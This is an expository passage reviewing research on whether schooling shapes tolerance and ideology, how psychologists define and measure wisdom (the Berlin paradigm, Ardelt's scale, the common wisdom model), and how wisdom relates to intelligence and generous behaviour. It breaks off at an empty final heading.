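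Isen and his colleagues think able students may absorb more of what their professors teach. They doubt that other students are the main influence, since earlier research suggests that intelligent people resist peer pressure better than others. This reasoning is not very strong, because a roommate can also persuade a student with good arguments. The researchers also consider a less flattering explanation, that intelligent people are just quicker to adopt whatever views are prestigious on campus.

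The study could not establish that college caused the change. Intelligent students may choose more demanding programs or more progressive campuses, and people who skip college tend to marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional. Most participants were white and came from the Upper Midwest. The questionnaire also dealt mainly with private conduct, and someone can disapprove of obscenity without being intolerant of anyone.

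What students study may matter as much as whether they attend college. In preliminary results from Sweden, identical twins who had enrolled in the social sciences or humanities differed by about .3 of a standard deviation in economic ideology from those who had chosen science or engineering. This suggests that college doesn't change people only by training them to reason, since a physics degree should do that about as well as a sociology degree.

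### Tolerance or the school's own values

Schools teach values as well as knowledge and reasoning, and those values depend on who runs the schools. If schooling makes people tolerant by giving them knowledge and practice in reasoning, it should do so under almost any curriculum. But the Nazi government promoted at least eight years of schooling for German children, with an emphasis on loyalty to the regime, and an extra year of it probably would not have made a child more tolerant of Jews.

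Attitudes to foreign trade are one way to test how much the curriculum matters. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, 18 countries in Europe and East Asia carried out 20 reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling. People who stayed in school longer because of these reforms were later more willing to accept foreign imports, and less likely to think that foreign films, music and books were damaging their culture. The reforms had not moved them into jobs that gain from trade, so self-interest does not explain the change well.

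The effect depended heavily on what schools taught, as measured by experts' ratings of each country's curriculum. An extra year of schooling raised support for trade by almost 6 points where history lessons exposed pupils to a range of views, but by only half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero, where lessons did this less. The effect was 4.6 points under less nationalist curricula and almost nothing under more nationalist ones.

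No one assigned curricula to countries at random, though. Places with pluralist textbooks may also have had a freer press or more foreign visitors, and these could have helped schooling make people more open.

China provides a cleaner test, because the amount of schooling stayed the same while the textbooks changed. Between 2004 and 2010, almost every province introduced a new high school politics curriculum, through which the Communist Party intended to shape students' beliefs. The education ministry wanted students to form "a correct worldview". The new textbooks praised state-owned companies, warned that markets alone lead to chaos, and presented the government as bound by law.

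Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school just before or after their province switched to new textbooks. Each province switched for all of its new students at once, so the researchers could compare the change from one year's entrants to the next in provinces that switched and provinces that didn't. Suppose trust in officials rose by 2 points between two years' entrants in a province that kept the old books, but by 7 points in a province that switched between those years. The new books would then account for about 5 points, since the other 2 would probably have happened anyway.

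Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic, but were more skeptical of democracy without limits and of free markets. All of these changes were in the direction the government wanted. The students could look up other views online, and they presumably knew the party had political reasons for what it taught them.

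The students might only have been repeating what they had learned for the exam. Cantoni and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding questions that resembled exam questions, and the answers suggest that the students weren't just reciting. The new textbooks also promoted environmental protection, but students who had used them were less supportive of environmental policies. If they had been repeating the official line, they would have been more supportive. The students' behavior changed less than their opinions, although those who had used the new textbooks were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds.

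The government had less success in promoting tolerance. It wanted students to see the Han majority and China's ethnic minorities as one people, and the new textbooks covered this idea at length. Students' views moved slightly in that direction, but the change could have been due to chance, and students were no more likely to have cooperated with members of minorities. People's opinions of a distant government may be easier to change than their feelings about other ethnic groups.

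The survey covered only students at one of China's most selective universities, and under a fifth of its undergraduates took part. Other students may have learned less from the books. But Isen and his colleagues believe the most able students absorb the most from their lessons. If so, intelligence may increase the influence of whoever writes the curriculum, even if the lessons are wrong.

A defender of education could reply that pluralist teaching differs from indoctrination. A teacher who presents three accounts of a war gives pupils the means to disagree with her, whereas one who presents only the patriotic account does not. If so, pupils at pluralist schools come closer to working out their tolerance for themselves. A nationalist parent might answer that the teacher has still taught them a value, namely that their own country's account deserves no special trust.

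The parent has a point, but the reply is stronger where tolerance depends on facts. Someone who dislikes immigrants because he believes they commit most of the crime in his town will have less reason to dislike them if he learns that they don't, whoever teaches him. Someone who dislikes them because they are foreign would have to change what he cares about. Schools usually try to teach facts and values together, so none of these studies can show how much attitudes would change if people learned only the facts.

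## How psychologists define and measure wisdom

Intelligence and schooling seem to have modest effects on people's values. Wisdom may have a larger effect, but psychologists disagree on how to measure it. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, list eight measures. For many pairs of these measures, about four in ten people who score in the top half on one would score in the bottom half on the other.

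Some measures of wisdom are performance measures, in which people talk or write about a difficult problem and trained raters score their responses. The others are self-report measures, in which people describe themselves, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with a list of statements.

### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin created the first major performance measure of wisdom. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expert knowledge about how to plan, manage and understand a good life. They compare it to expertise in chess or physics, except that life's problems are much less clearly defined.

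Participants hear a short problem about an invented person. In one, a good friend telephones to say that he or she has decided to commit suicide. In another, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Participants say aloud what the person should consider and do, and raters score a transcript from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria:

- **Factual knowledge** about human nature, relationships, social norms and the way lives tend to go.
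- **Procedural knowledge**, such as how to give advice, handle a conflict or change course when a plan fails.
- **Lifespan contextualism**, or awareness that a problem depends on a person's age, circumstances, culture and period in history.
- **Value relativism**, or recognizing and tolerating differences in what people and societies care about.
- **Recognition and management of uncertainty**, which means knowing that one has only part of the picture and cannot foresee the future, and finding ways to act anyway.

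The name "value relativism" is a little misleading, because Baltes and Staudinger do not think all values are equally good. They believe that some are universal and that wisdom includes a concern for the common good.

Researchers generally call an answer wise only if it scores above 5 on all five criteria. Few people get close. Clinical psychologists, who discuss problems like these for a living, averaged 3.8 in two studies. They did better than other professionals, but the test might have favored people who had studied psychology. To check this, the Berlin group tested 21 public figures whom a panel of non-psychologists had picked as wise. None was a psychologist, and they did at least as well as the clinicians.

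### Scoring two answers to the marriage problem

A poor answer to the problem of the 15-year-old might go like this:

"At fifteen? No. Her parents should forbid it and make her concentrate on school. If she argues, they should stop her from seeing the boy. She'll get over him in a month."

A good answer might be:

"I'd want to know why she is in such a hurry. She might be pregnant, desperate to get away from home, or very much in love. In many places she couldn't legally marry yet. I'd ask her what she thinks marriage would change. I wouldn't start by forbidding it, because she might stop talking to me. If home is the problem, perhaps she could stay with an aunt. A year feels like forever at fifteen, but by twenty she may want to study or live somewhere else. Her family may see an early marriage as honorable, and I'd listen to that, but I'd need to be sure nobody was pushing her. I'd advise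 her to wait, but I could be wrong about what is going on, so I'd talk to her again in a few weeks and change my advice if I learned something new."

A rater might score them as follows:

| Criterion | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 2: knows that school matters, but not why a girl might want to marry | 6: gives several likely reasons and mentions the law |
| Procedural knowledge | 2: offers only orders and punishment | 6: suggests what to ask, what to avoid and another place to live |
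| Lifespan contextualism | 1: ignores her situation and her future | 6: considers her home, her age and her life at twenty |
| Value relativism | 1: allows for only one view of marriage | 6: takes the family's view seriously without giving in to it |
| Uncertainty | 1: is sure how she will feel in a month | 6: admits a possible mistake and plans to check |
| Average | 1.4 | 6.0 |

Without its last two sentences, the good answer might score only 3 for uncertainty. Its average would still be 5.4, but researchers would no longer call it wise.

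Both speakers advise against the marriage, so the difference in their scores comes from how much they considered. In the low-scoring answer that Baltes and Staudinger published, the speaker calls the idea crazy and irresponsible. The high-scoring speaker agrees that marrying at 15 is usually bad but imagines exceptions, such as a girl who is terminally ill or who lives in another culture. Some people would consider the blunt refusal morally better, since a girl of that age cannot easily judge what she is agreeing to. Broader thinking earns a higher score, but someone can think broadly and still reach a bad conclusion.

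### Balance, character and life experience

The psychologist Robert Sternberg's balance theory focuses more on the solution than on the thinking behind it. According to Sternberg, a wise solution serves the common good by balancing a person's own interests, other people's interests and those of the wider world. It also balances short-term and long-term consequences, and the options of adapting to a situation, changing it or leaving it. For example, a nurse on an understaffed ward could work longer hours, press the hospital to hire more people, or resign. To choose wisely, she would have to consider her own health, her colleagues and her patients, this week and over the next few years. The theory has been influential, but Glück and Weststrate list no standard test for it.

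Monika Ardelt treats wisdom as a set of personality traits with three dimensions. The cognitive dimension is a desire to understand life in depth, the reflective dimension is a willingness to look at things from many perspectives, and the affective dimension is compassion for others. Her Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 14 cognitive, 12 reflective and 13 affective statements. People respond to each on a five-point scale, and their score is the average. Agreeing with a statement like "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" raises the score. Many other statements, such as "Ignorance is bliss", describe a lack of wisdom. Researchers reverse the answers to these, so the strongest agreement counts as 1 instead of 5.

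Judith Glück and Susan Bluck, who developed the MORE model, think that people need four resources to become wiser through difficult experiences such as a divorce or a serious illness. These are mastery (accepting that much of life is beyond one's control while trusting oneself to cope), openness, reflectivity, and emotional sensitivity and regulation. Researchers interview people about a hard event or conflict in their own lives, and raters score the transcripts for these resources.

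Researchers often use three other measures. In the Bremen wisdom paradigm, which adapts the Berlin criteria to personal wisdom, people talk about what they are like as a friend. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40 statements about difficult experiences, reminiscence, openness, humor and handling emotions. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory measures inner peace and feeling part of a greater whole.

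### Measures of wise reasoning

Igor Grossmann's wise reasoning task is closer to the Berlin method. People read about a personal or social conflict and explain how it might unfold and why. Raters look for the four features of wise reasoning, including intellectual humility and a search for compromise. For example, someone who reads about residents and shopkeepers fighting over a street market would score low if they predicted only that the shopkeepers will win because they have more money. They would score higher if they added that the residents may depend on the market too, that people may be less angry by winter, and that the two sides might agree on shorter hours.

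The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale is a self-report measure of similar features. People recall a recent conflict and rate how much they did each of 21 things, such as "Put myself in the other person's shoes". In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues asked about a single event because they thought general self-descriptions were more open to bias. Someone who thinks of himself as fair-minded will agree that he listens to others, but he may remember that he did not listen during a particular conflict. In tests with 4,463 people, scores on the scale appeared to be independent of biases such as the bias blind spot.

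### The common wisdom model

In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle some of their disagreements, guided by a survey of scientists in the field. They produced the common wisdom model. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt, 2020) summarizes the model as the morally grounded use of metacognition in reasoning and solving problems. Metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking.

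The model has two parts, moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition. Moral aspirations include balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth over dishonesty, and caring about humanity as a whole. Perspectival metacognition means seeking, comparing and balancing different viewpoints on problems that have no single correct answer.

### Perspectival metacognition

Ordinary metacognition includes checking a calculation or monitoring one's memory, where there is a fact to get right. A man who doubts his share of a restaurant bill, for example, can add up the figures again. But suppose his wife has a job offer abroad while his father is ill at home. Going over their reasons again may not reveal a mistake, because the couple are torn between things that both matter. The most they can do is see the situation as clearly as possible from every relevant point of view and then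 decide.

In 2026 Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, an article on how to make AI systems wiser, divided perspectival metacognition into six components:

| Component | What it involves | In the couple's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one does and does not know | Admitting that they do not know how ill he is |
| Scenario flexibility | Imagining different ways things could go | Picturing a quick recovery and a sudden decline |
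| Context adaptability | Seeing how this case resembles or differs from others | Noticing that a friend who moved away had healthy parents |
| Epistemic deference | Being willing to rely on others' expertise | Trusting the doctor's forecast over their own |
| Perspective seeking | Finding out how others see the matter | Asking the father what he wants |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognizing and reconciling competing interests | Looking for a plan that respects her career and his father |

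Johnson and colleagues explain how these skills help people choose among rules of thumb, which often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" is advice to be cautious, but "he who hesitates is lost" is advice to act quickly. The couple might be torn between putting family first and not missing a rare opportunity.

Perspectival metacognition helps people get the information they need to apply their rules, as when the couple realize how little they know and call the doctor. It also helps them decide which rule suits the case. Putting family first probably fits better if the father has only months to live, but the other rule may fit better if his condition is stable and the offer expires on Friday. Finally, it helps people notice when a rule gives a bad result. If moving would leave the man's sister to do all the caring, the couple should think again. Grossmann and Weststrate's recent review,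 *Navigating the Unknown*, draws a similar distinction. Proverbs, stories and role models suggest what to do, and perspectival metacognition regulates which of these people use and when.

The account is less helpful when both rules still seem to fit. The couple may know all the relevant facts but not how much a career is worth compared with a father's last year. They would have to decide which they care about more, and perspectival metacognition does not determine that.

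### Emotion and the integrative model

Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, argues that the common model describes wise reasoning well but leaves out emotions, which people have to manage to act wisely. She writes that after more than 20 years of studying wisdom she can give answers that would probably score well, but she sometimes still yells and slams doors, or at least wants to. In an earlier survey, 30 experts rated how important various characteristics are to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9. Empathy averaged 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0, close to the 8.8 for recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. Glück suspects that the common model lacks these emotional qualities because it includes only what most researchers agreed on.

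A defender of the model could answer that it covers compassion under moral aspirations, and that calmness is a condition for wisdom rather than a part of it, just as sleep helps people do arithmetic but isn't part of mathematical ability. This reply is reasonable if the model is only about reasoning, but Glück would then prefer to call it a model of wise reasoning.

Glück and Weststrate's integrative model tries to combine the two views. Its three cognitive components are knowledge about life and oneself, metacognitive capacities, and self-reflection. Its three noncognitive components are curiosity and open-mindedness, concern for others, and emotion regulation. In a heated situation, people who lack the noncognitive components cannot make full use of the cognitive ones. A therapist may calmly help a client through a divorce but behave terribly in her own because she is too angry to use what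 she knows. Kind, calm people who know little about life would not act wisely either, because the model requires both groups of components.

This explains why the same person can be wise one day and foolish another, which models based only on reasoning do not explain well. But much of it still needs testing. Glück and Weststrate admit that no study has checked whether people who know more about life are wiser, because everyone has assumed they are. Researchers also cannot easily provoke a real family crisis to watch how people behave.

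### Reading other people's minds

In *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, Lees and Young (2020) object that the 2020 model also omits theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The model excludes this ability from perspectival metacognition, which it treats as thinking about one's own thinking.

Lees and Young discuss an example from the original article in which someone has to catch a train to deliver the rings to a friend's wedding but has no ticket and could steal one from a distracted, wealthy-looking passenger. An unwise person thinks only that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one also sees that missing the wedding would be disloyal. Lees and Young ask how anyone would notice this without imagining how the friend would feel. They also doubt that the example involves metacognition, since people can weigh loyalty against honesty without thinking about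 their own thoughts, just as they can weigh taste against health when ordering lunch.

Some preliminary evidence suggests that the perspective-taking in wisdom research is distinct from theory of mind. In practice, a person can also have one without the other. For example, a swindler may judge his victims' thoughts and feelings accurately, and a wise woman may realize that she cannot tell what her son is feeling and ask him. But Lees and Young are right that considering another viewpoint usually requires some idea of what the other person thinks. They suggest testing whether wiser people judge others' thoughts and feelings more accurately, which they believed nobody had done by 2020. Johnson and colleagues move some way toward their position, since half of the components on their list involve other people.

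### Morality in the definition

If psychologists define wisdom as including moral aspirations, then wise people have good values by definition, and no study could show otherwise. The measures have a similar problem. A third of the statements on Ardelt's scale are about compassion, so we should expect high scorers to be more empathetic. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, found that empathy had a correlation of .26 with Ardelt's scale but −.01 with the Berlin measure.

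The main argument for including morality in the definition of wisdom is that people use the word that way. Baltes and Staudinger report that people generally associate wisdom with good intentions, and few would call a brilliant swindler wise. Sternberg distinguishes wisdom from practical intelligence by its aim of serving the common good. This may be right about the word, but combining reasoning and morality in one definition makes it harder to find out whether one leads to the other. To study that, it is better to measure reasoning separately and compare it with how people treat others.

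Even measures of reasoning include some moral assumptions. Grossmann's task gives people higher scores for seeking compromise. That is usually sensible in a family quarrel, but an abolitionist was not foolish to refuse to compromise with slaveholders.

The common model is also unclear about how its two parts affect each other. Lees and Young note that its creators sometimes describe moral aspirations as the motive for perspectival metacognition, and sometimes describe the metacognition as what allows people to put aside their own interests. If the parts are independent, some people will have good intentions but poor judgment, while others will understand other people's viewpoints and use that understanding to manipulate them. If perspectival metacognition produces moral aspirations, training people in it could improve their values.

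In *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) replied to the critics by clarifying what they meant by morality and how the two parts are related. They also argued that researchers need a shared model because they often use one word for different things or different words for the same thing. But the debate continued, and the organizers of the International Wisdom Summit (2021) surveyed scholars from several fields to find out where they disagreed about wisdom, morality and culture.

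Johnson and colleagues suggest that self-interest may connect the two parts. When people deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect, serving the common good may be the best way to serve themselves. That would explain why a thoughtful shopkeeper treats her regular customers fairly, but not why she should be fair to a tourist who will never come back or write a review.

### How far the measures agree

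Glück and colleagues gave four of the measures to people in the Austrian province of Carinthia. They recruited 47 whom others had nominated as wise in response to newspaper and radio appeals, and 123 who had not been nominated. Everyone filled in the three questionnaires, but only 94 people's Berlin answers were scored. The correlations were:

| | Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | Berlin paradigm |
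|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | .26 | .58 | .25 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | – | .50 | .23 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | – | – | .30 |

Most of these correlations are low for tests that are all meant to measure wisdom. At a correlation of .25, someone in the top half on Ardelt's scale has only a 58% chance of being in the top half on the Berlin measure.

Random error alone does not seem to explain this. Two measures of exactly the same thing should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. In this study the reliabilities were .86 for Ardelt's scale and .85 for the Berlin measure, so the expected correlation is

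√(.86 × .85) ≈ .85

which is more than three times the actual figure. However, each person answered only one Berlin problem, about people who have not achieved what they wanted in life. The .85 does not show how much scores would change with a different problem, so the Berlin measure may be less reliable than it seems.

Glück and Weststrate compare wisdom researchers to the blind men in an Indian story who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. To test the idea that different measures capture different parts of wisdom, they count how many components of their integrative model each measure covers. Across ten published correlations between measures, those with more components in common tended to agree more closely (a correlation of .78). This supports their view, but ten correlations are few, and they assigned the components themselves when several of the correlations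 were already known.

Better evidence comes from interviews about difficult events in people's lives. Raters scored the same transcripts by the standards of four different wisdom models, and these ratings correlated at .70 to .80. Ratings by Ardelt's criteria and the Berlin criteria correlated at .72, while the original tests for those two models correlated at only .25. The theories may therefore be more alike than the tests. But the ratings could also correlate highly because articulate storytellers impressed raters whichever criteria they used.

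It is hard to say which measure is best, because nobody has an independent way to identify wise people. Glück and Weststrate contrast this with firefighting, where experts can be identified by how safely and efficiently they control a fire. Nominations are a rough substitute. The nominees in Carinthia scored higher on all four measures, by about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, but they were also better educated and had larger vocabularies. When Glück and colleagues adjusted for education and vocabulary, the differences on the questionnaires hardly changed, but the difference on the Berlin measure was no longer statistically significant.

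### Self-flattery

Most people would like to be wise, so they may exaggerate their wisdom on questionnaires. Wise people may understate theirs because they know their own faults. A man who has never noticed how often he interrupts could describe himself as a better listener than a woman who is trying to stop interrupting.

In Carinthia, scores on the questionnaires were mostly in the upper half of the possible range, while scores on the Berlin test were mostly in the lower half. The Berlin test may be harder, but an earlier study found more direct evidence that people flatter themselves on the questionnaires. People who tended to deceive themselves in their own favor scored higher on the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (a correlation of .26). Ardelt's scale correlated at .20 with this kind of self-deception and at .24 with trying to make a good impression, although Ardelt herself had found no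 such link.

Reversed statements help only partly. One of Ardelt's is "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own". A wise person might disagree because she sees her own part in her troubles, but so might a lucky person for whom things rarely go wrong.

Performance measures make it harder for people to flatter themselves, because they do not know how their answers are scored. Telling people to give a wise answer even made some of them do worse. But an intelligent person may know what a thoughtful answer sounds like and still behave differently at home. Neither performance measures nor self-reports show directly how someone acts in a real crisis.

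### Whether wisdom is one stable trait

Psychologists have often assumed that wisdom is a single trait that produces all the features of wise reasoning, much as an infection can produce both a fever and a cough. Alternatively, the features may be distinct but affect each other, which psychologists call a network. For example, a woman who considers her sister's side of a quarrel may become less sure of her own and therefore more willing to compromise.

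In *Wisdom Reconsidered*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities by following 499 North American adults for a year. Participants repeatedly described a bad experience and rated how much they had shown each of the four features. A network model fitted their answers better than a single-trait model did. People's use of these features also changed more over time than their personality or well-being did.

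Smith and colleagues found that the features were related differently within one person over time than across different people. Faster typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. So even if humble people are usually better at finding compromises, making someone humbler may not make them better at it.

These results may overstate how unstable wisdom is, because participants described different experiences each time, and an argument with a boss calls for different thinking than a parent's illness does. Tests that present standard problems give steadier results. In the Berlin research, correlations between adults' scores a year apart ranged from .65 to .94. People may have a fairly stable ability to reason wisely about a stranger's problems but use it unevenly in their own lives, as the integrative model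 predicts.

Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, also found that how wisely the same person reasoned varied widely. People reasoned more wisely about situations that involved others than about those that did not. When they reasoned more wisely than usual, they also felt better and were more forgiving. The researchers found only a few such links when they compared people by how wisely they usually reasoned. Mood may explain part of the pattern, since someone who has already forgiven a colleague may remember having been more open-minded during the argument.

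## How wisdom relates to intelligence and to moral conduct

More intelligent people do slightly better on performance measures of wisdom, but they don't describe themselves as wiser. People who report reasoning wisely tend to give a little more to charity and to volunteer more often. The link with conduct is hard to interpret, because some definitions of wisdom already include good intentions.

### Intelligence and scores on wisdom tests

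Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, combined the results of studies that used any of eight wisdom measures, including 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 groups of people. Some studies reported several correlations for the same people, such as one with vocabulary and one with abstract reasoning, so Dong and colleagues used a statistical model that does not treat these as independent. About 41% of the correlations came from unpublished work, and published and unpublished results had the same average, so selective publication probably did not distort the results much.

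| Wisdom measure | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All performance measures | .15 | .09 to .21 |
| Berlin paradigm | .22 | .17 to .28 |
| Bremen paradigm | .08 | −.03 to .19 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning task | .05 | −.01 to .11 |
| All self-report measures | .03 | −.05 to .11 |

Of the wisdom measures taken individually, only the Berlin paradigm was clearly linked to intelligence. Across all the measures, wisdom's correlation was .21 with crystallized intelligence but only .07 with fluid intelligence.

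One explanation is that intelligence mainly helps with the knowledge part of wisdom. Two of the five Berlin criteria assess knowledge about life, so someone who has read about grief, pensions and family law will have more to say about a stranger's troubles. Raters of Grossmann's task look instead for qualities such as admitting uncertainty and considering both sides, which don't require much information. People with large vocabularies may also just sound wiser. Dong and colleagues examined the type of wisdom measure and the type of intelligence test separately, so the figure for crystallized intelligence could be high partly because researchers often paired vocabulary tests with the Berlin paradigm.

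People in Carinthia whom their neighbors had nominated as wise showed a similar pattern. They had larger vocabularies than the comparison group, but Glück and colleagues found them no better at inductive reasoning, a standard test of fluid intelligence. The Berlin scoring rules cannot explain this result, because the neighbors did not score anyone on set criteria. However, neighbors may also be impressed by people who speak well.

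Across all measures, wisdom had a correlation of .29 with openness, the personality trait of being curious and receptive to new ideas, and .12 with intelligence. Much of that difference comes from questionnaires. For performance measures alone, the correlations were .18 for openness and .15 for intelligence. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, which counts openness as one of its five parts, had the highest correlation with openness, at .45.

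### What a correlation of .15 could promise

Suppose that the correlation of .15 were entirely causal, and that each extra point of intelligence added the same amount of wisdom. Someone who gained three standard deviations of intelligence, or 45 IQ points, would then gain

.15 × 3 = .45 standard deviations of wisdom

A person of average wisdom would move up to about the 67th percentile. The same person would reach about the 75th percentile with the Berlin paradigm's correlation of .22, but only the 58th with the correlation of .07 for fluid intelligence. So even a very large gain in intelligence would leave most people well short of exceptional wisdom.

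Nobody has shown that the correlation is causal. A curious child may read a lot, which builds vocabulary, and may also wonder why the neighbors are getting divorced. Her curiosity would raise both her intelligence and wisdom scores, and making her more intelligent by some other means might not make her wiser. Education could also raise both scores. The causal effect could also be larger than the correlation suggests if, for example, intelligent people tend to choose careers that leave them little time to learn about other people's lives.

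No one has shown that the relation stays linear at high levels of intelligence. Only about one person in 740 scores three or more standard deviations above average on an intelligence test, so ordinary studies include almost nobody at that level. The line could flatten well below that level, or become steeper.

Unreliable measures could also be hiding a stronger link. Random error in either test weakens the correlation between them:

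observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

An intelligence test might have a reliability of .9. If the wisdom test's reliability were only .5, an observed correlation of .15 would imply a true correlation of .15 ÷ √(.9 × .5), or about .22. The gain from 45 IQ points would then be .67 of a standard deviation. For the true correlation to be as high as .50, the wisdom test's reliability would have to be about .10, which would make it nearly useless.

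Some error of this kind is likely. When Glück and colleagues had two trained students rate each Berlin criterion, their ratings correlated at .72 for procedural knowledge but only .47 for lifespan contextualism. But Dong and colleagues note that people score fairly consistently across different problems on both the Berlin and Grossmann tasks. Error may therefore explain some of why the link with intelligence is weak, but probably not most of it.

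### Whether wisdom requires some intelligence

Many wisdom researchers think that intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. On this view, a person who can't follow a complicated situation can't give wise advice about it, but many people who can follow it still give foolish advice. Ursula Staudinger, David Lopez and Paul Baltes (1997) found early support for the claim that intelligence isn't sufficient. In their study of the Berlin paradigm, creativity and thinking styles explained more of the differences between people's scores than intelligence did.

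Intelligence can be strictly necessary for wisdom even if the correlation between them is low. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 fall below the level of intelligence that wisdom requires, so none of them is wise. Of the other 80, 10 are wise, and further intelligence makes no difference to their chances. The correlation between being above the threshold and being wise is then only about .17, yet raising one of the 20 above it might give that person a one in eight chance of becoming wise.

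Glück and Scherpf (2022), in *Intelligence and wisdom*, tested in two studies whether intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom. If it is, the points on a graph with intelligence along the bottom and wisdom up the side should form a triangle. The top left corner should be empty, because nobody would have low intelligence and high wisdom, and the bottom right corner should contain many intelligent people who are not wise. Necessary condition analysis tests for the empty corner by drawing a ceiling over the points and measuring how much of the graph lies above it.

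In the first study, 318 adolescents and adults took the Berlin test. Crystallized intelligence seemed necessary for wisdom in every age group. Fluid intelligence seemed necessary only for adolescents and younger adults, and only up to a certain level. In the second study, of 155 adults, crystallized intelligence again seemed necessary for high scores on performance measures. On self-report measures, people with more crystallized intelligence scored somewhat higher, with no sign of a ceiling.

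The lack of anyone in the sample with both a very small vocabulary and a high wisdom score is weaker evidence than it looks. Both traits are rare, so a modest sample might include nobody with both even if they were unrelated. The Berlin test also requires people to put their thoughts into words. A farmer with little schooling might handle his sons' quarrel over the land wisely but score low because he can't explain to an interviewer what a stranger in his position should consider.

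If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom, though, the straight-line calculation is misleading. Greater intelligence would remove an obstacle for people below the threshold, but most people already above it would need something else to become wiser.

### Whether wiser people behave better

*Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior* (Andor, Grossmann and colleagues, 2024) used a preregistered survey of 13,500 people in nine European countries to test whether wiser people are more generous. Each participant decided how much of €100 to give to atmosfair, a charity that would spend it on local electricity grids powered by renewable energy. The researchers carried out the decisions of a randomly chosen 1% of participants, giving them a shopping voucher for whatever amount they had kept, so everyone had a reason to choose seriously.

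The researchers used two self-report measures of wisdom. Some participants answered a ten-statement version of the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale about a recent conflict. Others rated 15 similar statements about how they had just made their donation decision, and some did both.

People who scored one standard deviation higher for their thinking about the past conflict gave .08 of a standard deviation more. The figure was .13 for thinking about the donation itself. The researchers adjusted both figures for gender, age, education and income. If we read the figures as correlations, someone in the wiser half of the population has about a 53% or 54% chance of being in the more generous half.

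Wiser people also reported more of every other kind of helpful behavior in the survey, including giving blood, volunteering and voting. The figures for thinking about a past conflict ranged from .05 for voting in the last national election to .20 for following pandemic rules. Most of the links held up when Andor and colleagues took account of traits such as trust in others. As they point out, wisdom predicted conduct about as well as gender, age, education and income combined, but none of these predicted it well. Thinking about a past conflict accounted for 0.6% of the otherwise unexplained differences in donations, and the four background factors together for 1%.

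For donations, the figure of .08 is the more trustworthy of the two. People who have just given away €60 may want to believe that they thought about it carefully, so giving may have raised their wisdom scores, rather than wisdom making them give. This is less likely to have affected the other measure, which asked about a recent conflict, such as one with a sister or a colleague, that had nothing to do with atmosfair. However, more than half of the people asked couldn't recall a recent conflict, which left 3,527. People who exaggerate their thoughtfulness may also exaggerate how often they volunteer, though they could not exaggerate their donation in the experiment. This may not be a serious problem, since Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation (.01) between the full version of the conflict questionnaire and people's tendency to present themselves favorably.

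Some of the behaviors also partly reflect political views. Someone who thinks carbon projects waste money might keep the €100 and give it to a hospice, and would then look less generous in the experiment. Giving blood avoids this problem, and wiser people also reported doing more of it.

Andor and colleagues do not think wisdom is a form of altruism. In a dictator game, one person receives money and chooses how much to give a stranger. Without further context, the researchers would not necessarily expect wise people to give more. They think wise reasoning matters when the choice has a wider context, because it can lead people to consider that others may return a favor, that a gift may do lasting good, or that keeping everything would clash with their principles.

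Public goods games provide such a situation. Four players might each receive $10 and decide how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. A player who stops to think may notice that they would earn more by contributing nothing. In *Wise deliberation sustains cooperation* (2017), Grossmann, Justin Brienza and Ramona Bobocel reported that deliberation did less to undermine cooperation in such games when people reasoned wisely. If so, cooperation depends on how people think as well as how long. But the participants were students and volunteers from the United States, who may not be typical.

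Wisdom may also affect how people use their other abilities. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass* describes two studies in which creativity was more likely to accompany helpful behavior in people who scored high on wisdom, and more likely to accompany misconduct in morally difficult situations in people who scored low. This difference may help explain why studies of creativity and cheating disagree, if some samples included wiser people than others. The researchers found no evidence that wisdom affected the use of intelligence in the same way.

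The evidence linking wise reasoning to well-being is mixed. Grossmann and his colleagues reported in *A Route to Well-Being* (2013) that Americans who reasoned more wisely about conflicts were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, while intelligence showed no link with well-being. But when Dong and colleagues combined studies that used Grossmann's task, its correlation with happiness and life satisfaction was −.01, with a plausible range of −.16 to .14. Even a clear link would not show that wise reasoners behave more morally, since selfish people can be happy too.

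### The cunning perspective-taker

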